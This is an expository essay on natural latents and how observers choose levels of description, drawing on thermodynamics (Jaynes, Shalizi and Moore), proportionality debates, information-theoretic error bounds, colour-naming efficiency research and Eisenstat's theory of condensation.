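So far we have chosen the divisions by hand. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, the physicist Jaynes (1992) argues that thermodynamics always depends on such a choice. An experimenter specifies a thermodynamic state by the values of a few macroscopic variables, seldom more than four, that he or she observes or controls. Entropy measures how many microstates are compatible with those values. Two experimenters who control different variables can therefore assign different entropies to the same microstate without either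 being wrong.

In his example, argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically except that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element called Whifnium and A1 does not. Physicists today can't tell the two kinds apart. If someone removes a diaphragm separating a volume of A1 from a volume of A2 at the same temperature and pressure, the gases mix and no instrument registers a change. Physicists therefore assign this process an entropy change of zero, and all their predictions are correct.

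A century later Whifnium is available, and physicists assign the same process an entropy increase of

ΔS = −nR[f log f + (1 − f) log(1 − f)]

where n is the total number of moles and f is the fraction that is A1. This increase has practical consequences. A piston made of Whifnium lets A2 through but holds back A1, so the A1 pushes on it as it expands and does useful work. Adding a second piston, made of an element that lets through only A1, makes it possible to extract the full amount, TΔS. For one mole in equal parts at 300 K, that comes to about 1,700 joules.

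Someone who didn't know about the two kinds of argon would see this apparatus turn heat entirely into work while the argon seemed unchanged, which would appear to violate the second law of thermodynamics. Someone who knew that A2 was itself a mixture could in turn fool the better-informed physicist, and so on without end.

The natural latent differs between the two centuries because the physicists have different data. Today's physicists cannot record which kind each atom is, so their latent over chunks of argon in a piston is (T, P). Later physicists can, and in well-mixed argon f can be determined from any large chunk, so their latent is (T, P, f). The older latent is a function of the newer one. Jaynes notes that the later physicists can still use the old variables and will make correct predictions as long as they don't use the new pistons.

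In his account, the experimenter can choose the variables, but they must have reproducible relations to one another, such as P = ρRT. Within that limit, the choice depends on what people can do. This explains a good deal about the words "temperature" and "pressure". People can build a fixed wall that conducts heat and a sliding wall that transmits force, and they have named the natural latents across those walls.

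### Macrostates that predict themselves

Shalizi and Moore object to treating thermodynamics as purely a matter of the observer's knowledge. They argue that, on this view, an ice cube would melt because someone had become sufficiently ignorant of it. They accept that the observer chooses what to measure, but add a requirement that the observer doesn't control. A good macrostate (a class of microstates treated as equivalent) must contain all the information from past measurements that helps predict future ones.

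To construct such macrostates, they begin with the history of the chosen measurements. Two histories belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything that one might measure later:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2)

If the current measurements don't determine the causal state, the observer has left out a relevant variable. For example, predicting the next position of a particle moving at constant velocity requires its velocity as well as its current position. Similarly, predicting how a piece of iron will respond to a magnetic field requires knowing which fields were applied to it in the past, unless the observer also measures its current magnetization. The procedure can also remove distinctions that make no difference to later measurements.

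The result is unique for a given set of measurements and closely related to natural latents. A causal state is the coarsest function of the past that mediates between past and future. If an exact natural latent over past and future exists, it is also a mediator and a function of the past, so it determines the causal state. Because the latent is redundant, every mediator determines it, including the causal state. The two are therefore isomorphic. Causal states exist in more cases than natural latents, because they don't have to be determined by the future.

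Requiring a description to predict its own future rules out many poor choices but leaves several levels. A single class containing all microstates would predict itself perfectly but be useless, so the initial choice of measurements has to exclude it. One can also describe a gas or liquid either by its overall energy and volume or by the local density at each point. Both descriptions can predict their own futures, and Shalizi and Moore conclude that they coexist because they answer different questions.

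They do offer one way to compare levels. They divide the information a state gives about the future by the information needed to specify the state, and call the ratio its efficiency. They consider a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, in which only the internal energy fluctuates. Specifying that energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict its value a millisecond later, so its efficiency is 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and its efficiency over a nanosecond is about 0.5. The coarser description therefore scores higher, even though its prediction covers a much longer interval. But this method only compares descriptions that someone has already proposed.

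Shalizi and Moore also ask why temperature is useful for almost every kind of matter, when most macroscopic variables apply to only a few kinds, and say they know of no answer. Part of the answer may be that bodies made of very different materials can exchange energy through thermal contact, so temperature can be a natural latent between them. By contrast, the direction in which a liquid crystal's molecules point has no counterpart in most other materials.

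### Proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a different way to choose a level, by matching the detail of a cause to the detail of its effect. *Proportionality* (2021) describes his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things, who pecks at a scarlet target. Yablo holds that she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red. In another example, from *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a 32-pound picture falls off its hook, and the proportional cause is that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds.

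Applied to a gas, this principle can select a variable that failed earlier. Suppose a fire alarm sounds whenever the air around it is above 50 °C, and it goes off when the air is at 63 °C. The proportional cause is that the air was above 50 °C. Whether the air is above 50 °C was not a mediator between distant chunks of air. But it is exactly the natural latent if the two parts are the air and the alarm, and we record only whether the alarm is sounding. We can work it out from either part, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about the alarm from the rest of the air's state.

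If we replace the alarm with a thermometer, the effect is much finer, so the threshold is no longer enough and the latent is the temperature, to the precision of the thermometer's scale. Proportionality and naturalness therefore give the same answer in these cases, but proportionality determines a level only after someone has chosen the effect and how finely to describe it.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality can't select the right level even for a given effect. She criticizes the version developed by James Woodward, who treats causes as variables and asks what would happen if someone changed their values. She compares two variables for describing the cause of a car crash on a bend. One has the values "50 mph" and "20 mph", and the other "over 30 mph" and "not over 30 mph". Changing either variable from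 its first value to its second would have prevented the crash, so on her reading both satisfy the definition of proportionality, which therefore gives no reason to prefer the coarser one.

An obvious repair is to require that a variable's values cover all the possibilities, which rules out a variable whose only values are 50 and 20 mph. Franklin-Hall replies that this requirement favors explanations so general that they are almost empty. For instance, an explanation could cite a variable whose only values are "conditions sufficient for a crash" and "no such conditions". In later work, Woodward claims only that proportionality permits coarse variables, not that it requires them.

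Natural latents avoid part of this problem. A latent has a value for every possible state of the parts, so a variable defined only at 50 and 20 mph is not a candidate. Mediation excludes a variable that is too coarse for the chosen parts. But if we describe the parts coarsely enough, a variable that carries almost no information can satisfy both conditions, as the threshold did for the alarm. Franklin-Hall concludes that theories of explanation need substantive restrictions on which variables they allow. The variables that go into a division need such restrictions too.

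Robertson and Wilson (2024) point out in *Levels of Explanation* that levels of description are easy to produce, because any choice of which details to leave out gives one, even dropping decimal places. Temperature is natural over more divisions than "above 50 °C" is. Almost any two bodies in thermal contact will give temperature, whereas the threshold needs an alarm set to exactly 50 °C. This is a reason to expect a common word for temperature, though it doesn't make the threshold any less natural over its own division.

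### Hidden correlations from the past

The claim that temperature and pressure are mediators at all also faces a physical objection. Suppose one side of a closed room starts colder than the other, and the air then settles to a uniform temperature. The laws of motion are deterministic, so each starting microstate leads to exactly one later microstate. The air can therefore be in only a tiny fraction of the microstates compatible with its final temperature and pressure. An observer with unlimited computing power who knew how the room had started could use this to find further correlations between distant chunks.

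The objection rests on Liouville's theorem, according to which the motion of an isolated system never changes the volume that a set of microstates occupies. McGlynn (2025) explains that the entropy of an isolated system is therefore constant under J. Willard Gibbs's definition, which measures the spread of probability over exact microstates. The usual thermodynamic entropy still increases as the temperatures even out. The difference between the two entropies corresponds to correlations that the thermodynamic description ignores.

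These correlations can be enormous. Take one mole of a monatomic gas of uniform density, with half at 280 K and half at 320 K. When it has settled at 300 K, its thermodynamic entropy has risen by

ΔS = (3/4)R ln(300² / (280 × 320)) ≈ 0.028 joules per kelvin

which is about 3 × 10^21 bits. Not all of this is shared between any two chosen chunks, since much of it consists of relations within chunks or among many chunks at once. If the two parts are small and we leave out most of the gas, they probably share very little of it. But if the parts together cover the whole gas, temperature and pressure may be far from a mediator for the unlimited observer.

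Whether temperature and pressure mediate between chunks of gas always depends on the probabilities in someone's model. No human observer can track the hidden correlations, so in a human model the chunks are independent given temperature and pressure. The correlations also don't help with the predictions people make. In Jaynes's terms, they lie outside the variables that experimenters control, and in Shalizi and Moore's terms, they make practically no difference to later measurements of the chosen kind.

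Under this reply, the theorem about translation between two agents does not directly apply, because it assumes that they make the same predictions, and the human and the unlimited observer do not. Part of the result still holds. If the unlimited observer is uncertain about the temperature, they too can read it off any large chunk, so it is redundant in their model as well. Any mediator they use must therefore determine it, at least approximately. They would need a much finer latent to explain everything the chunks share, but they could still work out what a human means by "temperature".

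## How precise a latent may be

Temperature is only approximately redundant over distant chunks of gas, because fluctuations make the estimates from different chunks differ in the later decimal places. Rounding to fewer places makes the value easier to recover from each chunk, but leaves out some information that the chunks share. So after choosing the parts, an observer still has to choose how precise the latent should be.

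### Two errors and a bound

For two parts, the mediation error is I(X1; X2 | Λ), the information they still share given the latent. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2), where each is the uncertainty about the latent that remains given one part. A latent is approximately natural if neither error exceeds the error tolerance ε.

The theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable survives in a weaker form. If Λ has mediation error ε_med and Λ′ has redundancy error ε_red, Wentworth and Lorell prove that

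H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The terms match the steps of the exact proof. Treating Λ as the only link between the parts adds one error, and each copy of Λ′ that we attach to a part adds another.

If two latents are both natural within ε bits, each leaves at most 3ε bits of the other undetermined. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, they are isomorphic for most purposes. With a tolerance of 3 bits, they can belong to different levels of detail. For example, over the two firs in the four-tree model, an observer with this tolerance would accept G, which fails the mediation condition by 3 bits, as well as (G, S1).

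Requiring zero error is impractical. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post from June 2026, considers a random bit and its copy, where a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time. The two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but only a constant is exactly redundant, as with three flips of a coin of unknown bias. So there is no longer an exact latent, although nearly all the dependence remains.

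The post connects this to two older measures from information theory. Gács–Körner common information (1973) is the size of the largest redundant variable. Wyner common information (1975) is the least information a mediator can carry about the parts. For a bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the first measure is 0 bits, the second is 0.873 bits, and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal, and almost any noise prevents that.

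### A coin flipped two thousand times

According to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a long series of rolls determines a die's bias "to reasonable precision". What counts as "reasonable" matters a lot, as the example of a coin illustrates.

Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and take the two batches as the parts. Every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Only the numbers of heads, N1 and N2, matter, because the order of the flips within a batch doesn't help predict the other batch. Wentworth and Lorell work out one latent exactly for this example, but a normal approximation is enough to compare several.

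Before any flips, all 1,001 possible values of N1 are equally likely, so H(N1) = log2 1001 ≈ 9.97 bits. After seeing N2, we can estimate the bias p and predict N1 with a variance of about 2 × 1000 × p(1 − p). Half of this variance is the scatter of the first batch, and the other half is the error in our estimate of p. A normal distribution with variance v has entropy ½ log2(2πe v), and the average of ½ log2 p(1 − p) over all biases is −1.44. Hence

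H(N1 | N2) ≈ ½ log2(2πe × 2000) − 1.44 ≈ 6.09 bits

The batches therefore share 9.97 − 6.09 ≈ 3.88 bits.

Now let the latent be the first batch's frequency of heads, rounded into k equal bins. The first batch determines the bin exactly. The second leaves us in doubt mainly when the frequency lies near a boundary between bins. Around a boundary at b, the two frequencies typically differ by

s = √(2b(1 − b) / 1000)

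which is 0.022 when b is one half. Averaging our uncertainty about which side of the boundary the first frequency falls on gives about 2.61 × s bits, and we add this up over all the boundaries to get the redundancy error. With two bins the only boundary is at one half, and the error is 2.61 × 0.0224 ≈ 0.058 bits. This matches Wentworth and Lorell's exact figure for the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often.

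The rounded frequency has log2 k bits, and the second batch reveals all of them except the redundancy error. What it reveals is the part of the 3.88 shared bits that the latent explains, so

mediation error ≈ 3.88 − log2 k + redundancy error

| Latent | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 3.9 |
| Frequency in 2 bins | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Frequency in 4 bins | 0.16 | 2.0 |
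| Frequency in 8 bins | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| Frequency in 16 bins | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Exact count | 6.1 | 0 |

No level of rounding makes both errors small. They are equal at about 15 bins (log2 k = 3.88), where each is about two-thirds of a bit. Using fewer bins raises the mediation error above that, and using more raises the redundancy error.

The tolerance therefore determines which levels of detail qualify. A tolerance of 3 bits admits all four roundings in the table, 1.3 bits admits those with 8 and 16 bins, 1 bit admits only the one with 16, and half a bit admits none. The latents with 8 and 16 bins are nested and differ by one bit, yet at a tolerance of 1.3 bits both count as approximately natural over the same two batches. At that tolerance, the bound allows them to differ by up to 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 bits, which is as much information as the batches share, so the uniqueness result rules out almost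 nothing.

The bound is tighter when we apply it to a good mediator and a coarse redundant variable. The coin's true bias is an exact mediator, so it determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the limit falls to 0.058 bits.

Larger batches favour finer latents. With 100,000 flips in each batch, s is ten times smaller and the batches share about 7.2 bits. Rounding to 160 bins gives roughly the same errors as 16 bins did before. If we kept 16 bins, the redundancy error would fall to 0.07 bits, but the mediation error would rise to 3.3 bits because the batches would share much more detail than the latent contains. Two people who apply the same tolerance to the same coin can therefore settle on different levels of detail just because one has seen more flips.

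### What noise in a latent can buy

These figures use the strict definition of redundancy. Under the looser one, which allows noise in the latent, the redundancy error is only the information one part adds about the latent once we have seen the other, I(Λ; X2 | X1). The coin's bias is then a much better candidate, with no mediation error and a redundancy error of half a bit. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026) explains that the second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of our estimate and so removes half a bit of uncertainty, however many flips we began with.

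We can reduce this further by adding random noise to the bias, about as large as the sampling error of one batch (1.6 percentage points for a nearly fair coin). The mediation error and both redundancy errors then come to about 0.21 bits each. For pairs of Gaussian variables, the post derives the whole trade-off using a result by Sula and Gastpar. When the two variables are nearly identical, 0.21 bits is the lowest tolerance at which the pair has a natural latent, even with noise allowed.

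The same post gives a rule that holds for every distribution:

I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) = [I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2)] + I(X1; X2 | Λ)

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. The bracketed term is the information the latent carries about the parts beyond what they share, and the last term is the mediation error. Any detail beyond the shared information therefore adds to the redundancy errors.

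When a latent mediates almost perfectly, allowing slightly more mediation error greatly reduces the redundancy error. If two Gaussian variables have a correlation of 0.8, they share 0.74 bits, and a latent that explains all of this has a redundancy error of 0.42 bits for each variable. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained lowers the redundancy error to 0.26 bits.

### From noisy latents to definite ones

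A noisy latent is awkward as the meaning of a word, because two people who see all the data can still assign it different values. It would help to know that whenever a good noisy latent exists, a function of the data does almost as well. *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for a proof in April 2025, and Wentworth and Lorell announced one that August in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They believed the errors would grow at most about ninefold. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step in the proof that nobody could repair.

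Lorell published a replacement, *Redux*, in August 2026. He developed it with help from language models and checked it in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. For any two parts with finitely many possible values, the theorem guarantees a function of those parts whose total error is at most C times that of any noisy latent. The first proof gave C = 1771. Contributors soon lowered this to 698 and then to 96, and one of them reported a proof that C cannot be less than 1.948.

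For the coin, the blurred bias has a total error of about 0.62 bits, and the frequency in 16 bins has about 1.32, roughly twice as much. That fits Lorell's expectation that the true constant C lies between about 2 and 5. But the proven value, C = 96, is too large to be useful for this coin, because it only guarantees a total error below 60 bits. A latent that never varies already meets that bound. As *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* points out, such a latent is always available, and its only error is the information the parts share, here 3.9 bits. For now, the result rules out this trivial latent only when the noisy latent's total error is less than about a hundredth of the shared information.

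The version that keeps the mediation error unchanged and limits only the growth in redundancy error is false. A commenter on *Redux* posted a counterexample produced by Claude Opus 5, and the researcher who had proposed the version accepted it. In the counterexample, the data are a random bit and an imperfect copy of it, and the latent shows the original bit on a small fraction of occasions and a blank on the rest. This latent explains a little of the dependence and adds a little redundancy error. No function of the data can do the same, because a constant explains none of the dependence and any other function has at least as much redundancy error as the whole bit. A noisy latent can thus lie partway between two levels by alternating between them. Since a definite latent has to be at one level or the other, removing the noise may change the level.

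### Nearly equal predictions, opposite levels

The discussion so far assumes that the observers agree on the probabilities. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that when they disagree, their choices of level can diverge badly.

Let X1 be a million random bits sent into a communication channel, and X2 the million bits that come out. Carol is almost sure that the channel copies its input perfectly, while Dan is almost sure that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2^−50.

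In Carol's model, the whole input is a natural latent with a redundancy error of about 2^−30 bits, because the output almost certainly reveals it. In Dan's model, a constant is a natural latent with a mediation error of the same size. Both latents would pass a tolerance of a billionth of a bit, but Carol's contains a million bits and Dan's contains none. Yet the two models are only about 50 bits apart, measured by the evidence needed to move from one to the other. So there can be no general guarantee that models a small distance apart have similar natural latents.

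Some readers doubted that this was a defect. One replied that a single decisive experiment can rightly change which concepts a scientist uses, even if its result takes few bits to state. The example also looks less worrying once the observers share some data. If they compare 100 bits of input with the output and all of them match, Dan's odds move from 2^50 to 1 against copying to 2^50 to 1 in favour. A single mismatch rules out perfect copying for Carol too. The danger is greater for hypotheses that differ only about situations nobody has yet observed.

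The post suggests a more stable way to choose latents, which is to draw a new value for each part from its distribution given the other parts, and use the redrawn values as the latent. Carol's and Dan's latents then still differ by about a million bits of content, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. Wentworth and Lorell extended this to other pairs of distributions in July 2024, with a bound that worsens as the number of parts grows.

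Another approach is to test a latent against several hypotheses at once. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers a weighted average of models, such as several models of share prices. If a latent is approximately natural under the average and stays so when the weights change, it is approximately natural under every model in the average. Carol's and Dan's latents both fail this test. With equal weights on copying and noise, the whole input has a redundancy error of about half a million bits, and the constant has a mediation error of the same size. A speaker unsure which hypothesis is right has a reason to prefer a level that passes, if there is one.

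### How finely languages divide colour

Colour is a useful case for studying how much precision people choose, because shades vary continuously and languages differ in how many colour words they have. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) proposes that languages balance the complexity of a vocabulary against its accuracy.

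Let M be the speaker's mental representation of a colour, W the word, and U the colour that the listener has to identify. Complexity is I(M; W), the amount of detail from the representation that the speaker puts into the word. Accuracy is I(W; U), the amount that the word tells the listener about the colour. The Information Bottleneck principle, a general method for compressing data, selects the naming system that minimizes

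I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

The number β is how much complexity one would accept for an extra bit of accuracy. A higher β favours more numerous, narrower categories.

This trade-off is closely related to the two errors of a natural latent. If we take M and U as the parts and W as the latent, then, because the speaker chooses the word from M alone, the quantity to be minimized equals

I(W; M | U) + (β − 1) I(M; U | W)

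apart from a constant that no choice of words affects. The first term is the redundancy error in its looser form, and I(M; U | W) is the mediation error. So β − 1 is the weight on mediation. If β is 1 or less, nothing is gained by explaining more, and a single word for all colours is optimal.

We can use the same formula to choose among the latents for the coin, with the first batch replacing M and the second replacing U. Of the latents in the table, the constant is best until β reaches about 1.06. Above that, 2 bins are best, then 4 from 1.11, 8 from 1.23 and 16 from 1.59. A fixed β usually selects one latent, whereas a fixed tolerance can admit several nested ones at once.

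The World Color Survey provides data for testing such proposals. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* describes the survey, which covered 110 unwritten languages with an average of 24 speakers each. Every speaker named 330 coloured chips, shown one at a time. Zaslavsky and colleagues report that colour naming systems across languages are close to optimal by the Information Bottleneck standard. The systems also resemble the artificial ones that the principle generates, and β alone accounts for the differences between languages. As β rises, the optimal system changes in a series of abrupt transitions, and the researchers suggest that vocabularies may have developed along this path.

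If this is right, the structure of colour perception leaves speakers far less freedom than the number of possible ways to divide the colours would suggest, but it still leaves them more than one option. A language with three colour words and a language with eleven could both be efficient, at different values of β. The optimum also depends on which colours people need to talk about. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) argues that this need shapes naming alongside perception, so two communities with the same colour perception and the same β could still divide the colours differently.

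Colour words are also noisy in the sense discussed above, since speakers of one language sometimes disagree on what to call a borderline shade. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) notes that such inconsistency can be efficient under the Information Bottleneck account. Requiring every word to be an exact function of what the speaker sees would therefore fit actual usage poorly near category boundaries.

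The same paper extends the account to artifacts and animals, which do not vary smoothly as colours do. In 1984, Brown compared languages and proposed an order in which animal categories enter a vocabulary. In the paper, a series of increasingly detailed, efficient naming systems reproduces aspects of this order. The animal result is closer to the case of firs and trees, but it is weaker evidence than the close fit reported for colour because it matches only aspects of the order.

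Human biology may not be essential for languages to end up near the optimum. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on a game in which they had to tell colours apart. The networks developed naming systems that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This result depended on the networks sending discrete symbols, as speakers do when they use words. A discrete channel limits how much detail gets through, even when nobody is trying to economize.

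Researchers have also tried to separate the effects of learning a language from those of using it. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a debate over whether learners favour only simplicity, in which case the pressure to be informative must come from conversation. To examine this, the researchers measured the efficiency of colour vocabularies while simulated learners were still acquiring them.

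*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) combines the two pressures in neural networks. Each generation learned its words from the previous one and also used them to communicate. The resulting systems were efficient and similar to human ones, and neither learning alone nor communication alone produced this outcome as clearly. This suggests that a community can settle on a level of precision without anyone choosing a value of β, because learners must learn each word from limited examples and speakers must make themselves understood with it.

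## Condensation: one structure that holds every level

However precise a language's vocabulary is overall, its speakers use concepts at several levels of detail at once. An English speaker can call the same shirt "scarlet" or "red", and the same plant a "fir" or a "tree". Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which he set out in a 2025 paper, describes all the levels together. It sorts the information in the data into many latents, rather than looking for one that explains a set of parts, and labels each latent with the set of variables it helps to explain.

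### An information desk

Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) introduces the theory with the example of an information desk. Each guest asks one or more questions from a fixed list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with one or more of the questions, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any question the guest asks. The only goal is to minimize the total amount of text they fetch.

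Under these rules, a notebook on differential equations should be tagged with both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If each subject had its own copy of the mathematics, the clerks would have to fetch the same pages twice for a guest who asked about both. If a single notebook held the whole library, they would have to fetch everything for even the simplest question.

In Eisenstat's own version, the questions are random variables X1, ..., Xn, called givens, and the notebooks are random variables called latents. Each latent Y_A has a label A, the set of givens it contributes to. Two latents with the same label count as one. The latents whose labels include a given must together determine that given, since otherwise the clerks couldn't answer the question. The top latent contributes to all the givens, while a latent that contributes to only one given holds whatever is specific to that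 given.

Ordinary data compression minimizes the total size of the record, and one usually has to unpack a well-compressed file completely before reading any of it. Condensation minimizes how much of the record one has to read to answer each question. Demski later called the resulting property local relevance, meaning that a small piece of the record is enough to answer a typical question, as the title and abstract are enough to tell a paper's topic.

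### Scoring the four trees

Eisenstat defines two scores for a request Q, which is a set of givens. The simple score adds up the entropies of all the latents whose labels overlap Q. The conditioned score is

score(Q) = sum of H(Y_A | every Y_B with B ⊋ A), over all labels A that overlap Q

where B ⊋ A means that B contains A and at least one more given. Whenever the clerks fetch a notebook, they also fetch every notebook with a larger label that contains its own. The first notebook can therefore rely on the others, as a book on fluid mechanics can assume that the reader has the one on differential equations.

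Neither score can be lower than H(X_Q), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is *perfect* if its conditioned score equals this minimum for every request, and *simply perfect* if even its simple score does.

The four trees have a simply perfect condensation. The top latent is G, the 2 bits about trees in general. S1 has the two firs as its label, S2 has the two acacias, and each tree's private noise has only that tree. If the noise comes to 4 bits per tree, a request for both firs costs 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 bits, and a request for T1 and T3, a fir and an acacia, costs 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 16. Both figures equal the entropy of the trees requested. Other ways of filing the same information cost more:

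| Filing system | T3 | T1 and T2 | T1 and T3 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G for all trees, S1 and S2 by species, noise by tree | 9 | 13 | 16 | 24 |
| One notebook per tree | 9 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| G repeated in each species notebook, none for all trees | 9 | 13 | 18 | 26 |
| S1 moved to the notebook for all trees | 12 | 13 | 16 | 24 |
| Everything in one notebook | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

One notebook per question is perfect if guests ask only one question at a time, but a guest who asks about both firs would make the clerks fetch the 5 bits of (G, S1) twice. This answers a reader of Demski's review, who objected that one notebook per question would always be perfect. The other errors also make the clerks fetch more bits for particular requests. Leaving out the level "tree" adds 2 bits when a request includes both species, and filing fir traits as traits of all trees adds 3 bits when someone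 asks only about an acacia.

### When a condensation is perfect

Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Each latent Y_A is a function of Xi, for every given Xi in its label A.
2. Once we know all the latents whose labels strictly contain A, Y_A is independent of every other latent whose label is not contained in A.

The first condition is strong redundancy, applied to each latent over its own label. The second means that latents depend on one another only through the levels above them, so their joint probability is a product:

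P(all latents) = product of P(Y_A | every Y_B with B ⊋ A), over all labels A

To see where the conditions come from, let L_Q be all the latents that the clerks fetch for a request Q. These latents determine the answers, so we can split the excess cost into two terms, neither of which can be negative:

score(Q) − H(X_Q) = [score(Q) − H(L_Q)] + H(L_Q | X_Q)

The bracket is zero for every request exactly when the second condition holds. The last term is the information in the notebooks that the answers don't reveal. For a request about a single tree, this term is zero only if the tree reveals every latent that contributes to it, which is the first condition.

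### Why two good condensations agree

Suppose Carol and Dan each have a perfect condensation of the same givens, with the same probabilities. For any label A, let C_A be the latent Y_A together with every latent whose label contains A. By Eisenstat's agreement theorem, Carol's C_A and Dan's C_A are isomorphic for every A.

We can derive this by applying the uniqueness theorem for natural latents repeatedly. For the label {1, 2}, the first condition says that X1 and X2 each determine C_12. The second says that X1 and X2 are independent given the latents that contribute to both, and those latents are C_12. So C_12 is the natural latent over X1 and X2, and Carol's version must match Dan's. C_123 is the natural latent over C_12 and X3, and since Carol and Dan already agree on those two, they must also agree on C_123. Adding one given at a time extends the agreement to every label. In the tree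 model, the concept at the top is also the second-order latent over the fir concept C_12 and the acacia concept C_34.

The individual latents need not match. Carol may write only S1 in the fir notebook, while Dan writes (G, S1), which repeats what the notebook for all trees already contains. The conditioned score is 3 bits for either notebook, because the clerks already have G on the desk. S1 and (G, S1) become isomorphic only once we add G to both.

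The simple score would penalize Dan's repetition by 5 bits and so rule it out, but it would still leave some freedom in what each level stores. Suppose one bit of G records whether trees usually have a certain trait, and one bit of S1 records whether firs are unusual in this respect. Dan could instead record whether firs have the trait. His bit is just as short and as independent of G, but it is a different variable. So Carol and Dan must agree on the whole concept of a fir, but they can differ on which part of it to store at the level of firs.

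### Finding natural latents in a condensation

A perfect condensation contains the natural latent for every division into two parts. The natural latent for a division consists of all the latents whose labels overlap both parts. For example, only G's label overlaps both {T1, T2} and {T3, T4}, so G is their natural latent. Three latents and their labels are enough to find the natural latent for each of the 25 two-part divisions counted earlier.

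For a set of three or more separate givens, we get a weak natural latent by collecting every latent whose label includes at least two of them. If we leave out any one given, we can still recover each of these latents from another given in its label. Once we know all these latents, the information left in each given is shared with no other given in the set. For the four trees, this again gives (G, S1, S2).

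The condensation also gives a strong natural latent if the set has no finer structure, meaning that any latent contributing to two or more of its members contributes to all of them. The two firs meet this condition. T1, T2 and T3 don't, because S1 contributes to the first two but not the third. Both results also hold approximately for a nearly perfect condensation, though for the strong one, any finer latents inside the set must carry little information.

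In the other direction, any natural latent gives a simple condensation. We label Λ with all the givens, file each Xi under its own label, and leave the other labels empty. If Λ has an error tolerance of ε for both mediation and redundancy, the conditioned score for any request is at most 2ε above the minimum:

H(Λ) + sum of H(Xi | Λ) over Q  
≤ H(Λ) + H(X_Q | Λ) + ε  
= H(X_Q) + H(Λ | X_Q) + ε  
≤ H(X_Q) + 2ε

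The uniqueness of natural latents is therefore a special case of the agreement theorem, in which only one latent is shared. But Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that Carol can translate her natural latent into Dan's terms as long as his latent is a mediator, however much else it contains. The agreement theorem requires Dan to have condensed the data as well as Carol has, but it covers every level and works in both directions.

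Condensation also answers Rimon's question about the three boxes of donuts. To a good approximation, the size ratio is labelled with all three boxes, and the flavour ratio is labelled with only the two boxes that share it. The flavour ratio doesn't interfere with the size ratio, because they have different places in the same structure. Labels can also overlap without either containing the other, as "gears" and "components of this module" do in the machine described earlier, so the categories don't have to form a single branching hierarchy.

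### When one example is not enough

Real data rarely meet the first condition exactly, because one example usually doesn't reveal everything about its category. Suppose the givens are 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. Clusters in the same group have centres that are close together. One further variable with three values determines whether all the clusters are round, stretched along one diagonal, or stretched along the other.

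Many models could generate these points, but their conditioned scores differ. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on a request for all 36, but it needs all the earlier points to answer a request for the last one alone. A neural network that turns one list of random numbers into the whole picture has, in effect, a single notebook, so it also scores badly on small requests. A third model labels the shape variable with all 36 points, each group's centre with the points in that group, each cluster's centre with the points in that cluster, and the remaining scatter with single points.

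This third model comes close to the minimum for most requests. It doesn't reach the minimum because one point locates the centre of its cluster fairly well but not exactly. The excess is the remaining uncertainty about the centres and the shape.

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem extends the agreement result to such cases. Let V be one of Carol's concepts, and choose some sets of givens Q1, ..., Qm. Let U be all of Dan's latents whose labels overlap every one of these sets. Then

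H(V | U) ≤ H(V | X_Q1) + ... + H(V | X_Qm) + δ

The first m terms measure how badly each set of givens identifies Carol's concept. The last term, δ, measures how far Dan's latents are from meeting the second condition, and is zero if they meet it exactly. For two sets of one given each, the bound has the same form as the earlier one for natural latents, ε_med + 2ε_red.

The theorem is useful for clusters because it lets us choose larger sets. Suppose V is the centre of a cluster. Two separate sets of four points identify V better than two single points, so the first terms shrink. But larger sets also bring more of Dan's latents into U, including any that cover only part of the cluster but overlap both sets. Carol's concept is then nearly a function of a somewhat larger bundle of Dan's latents, and some of the information in her concept may lie in latents near the one that corresponds to it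 most closely.

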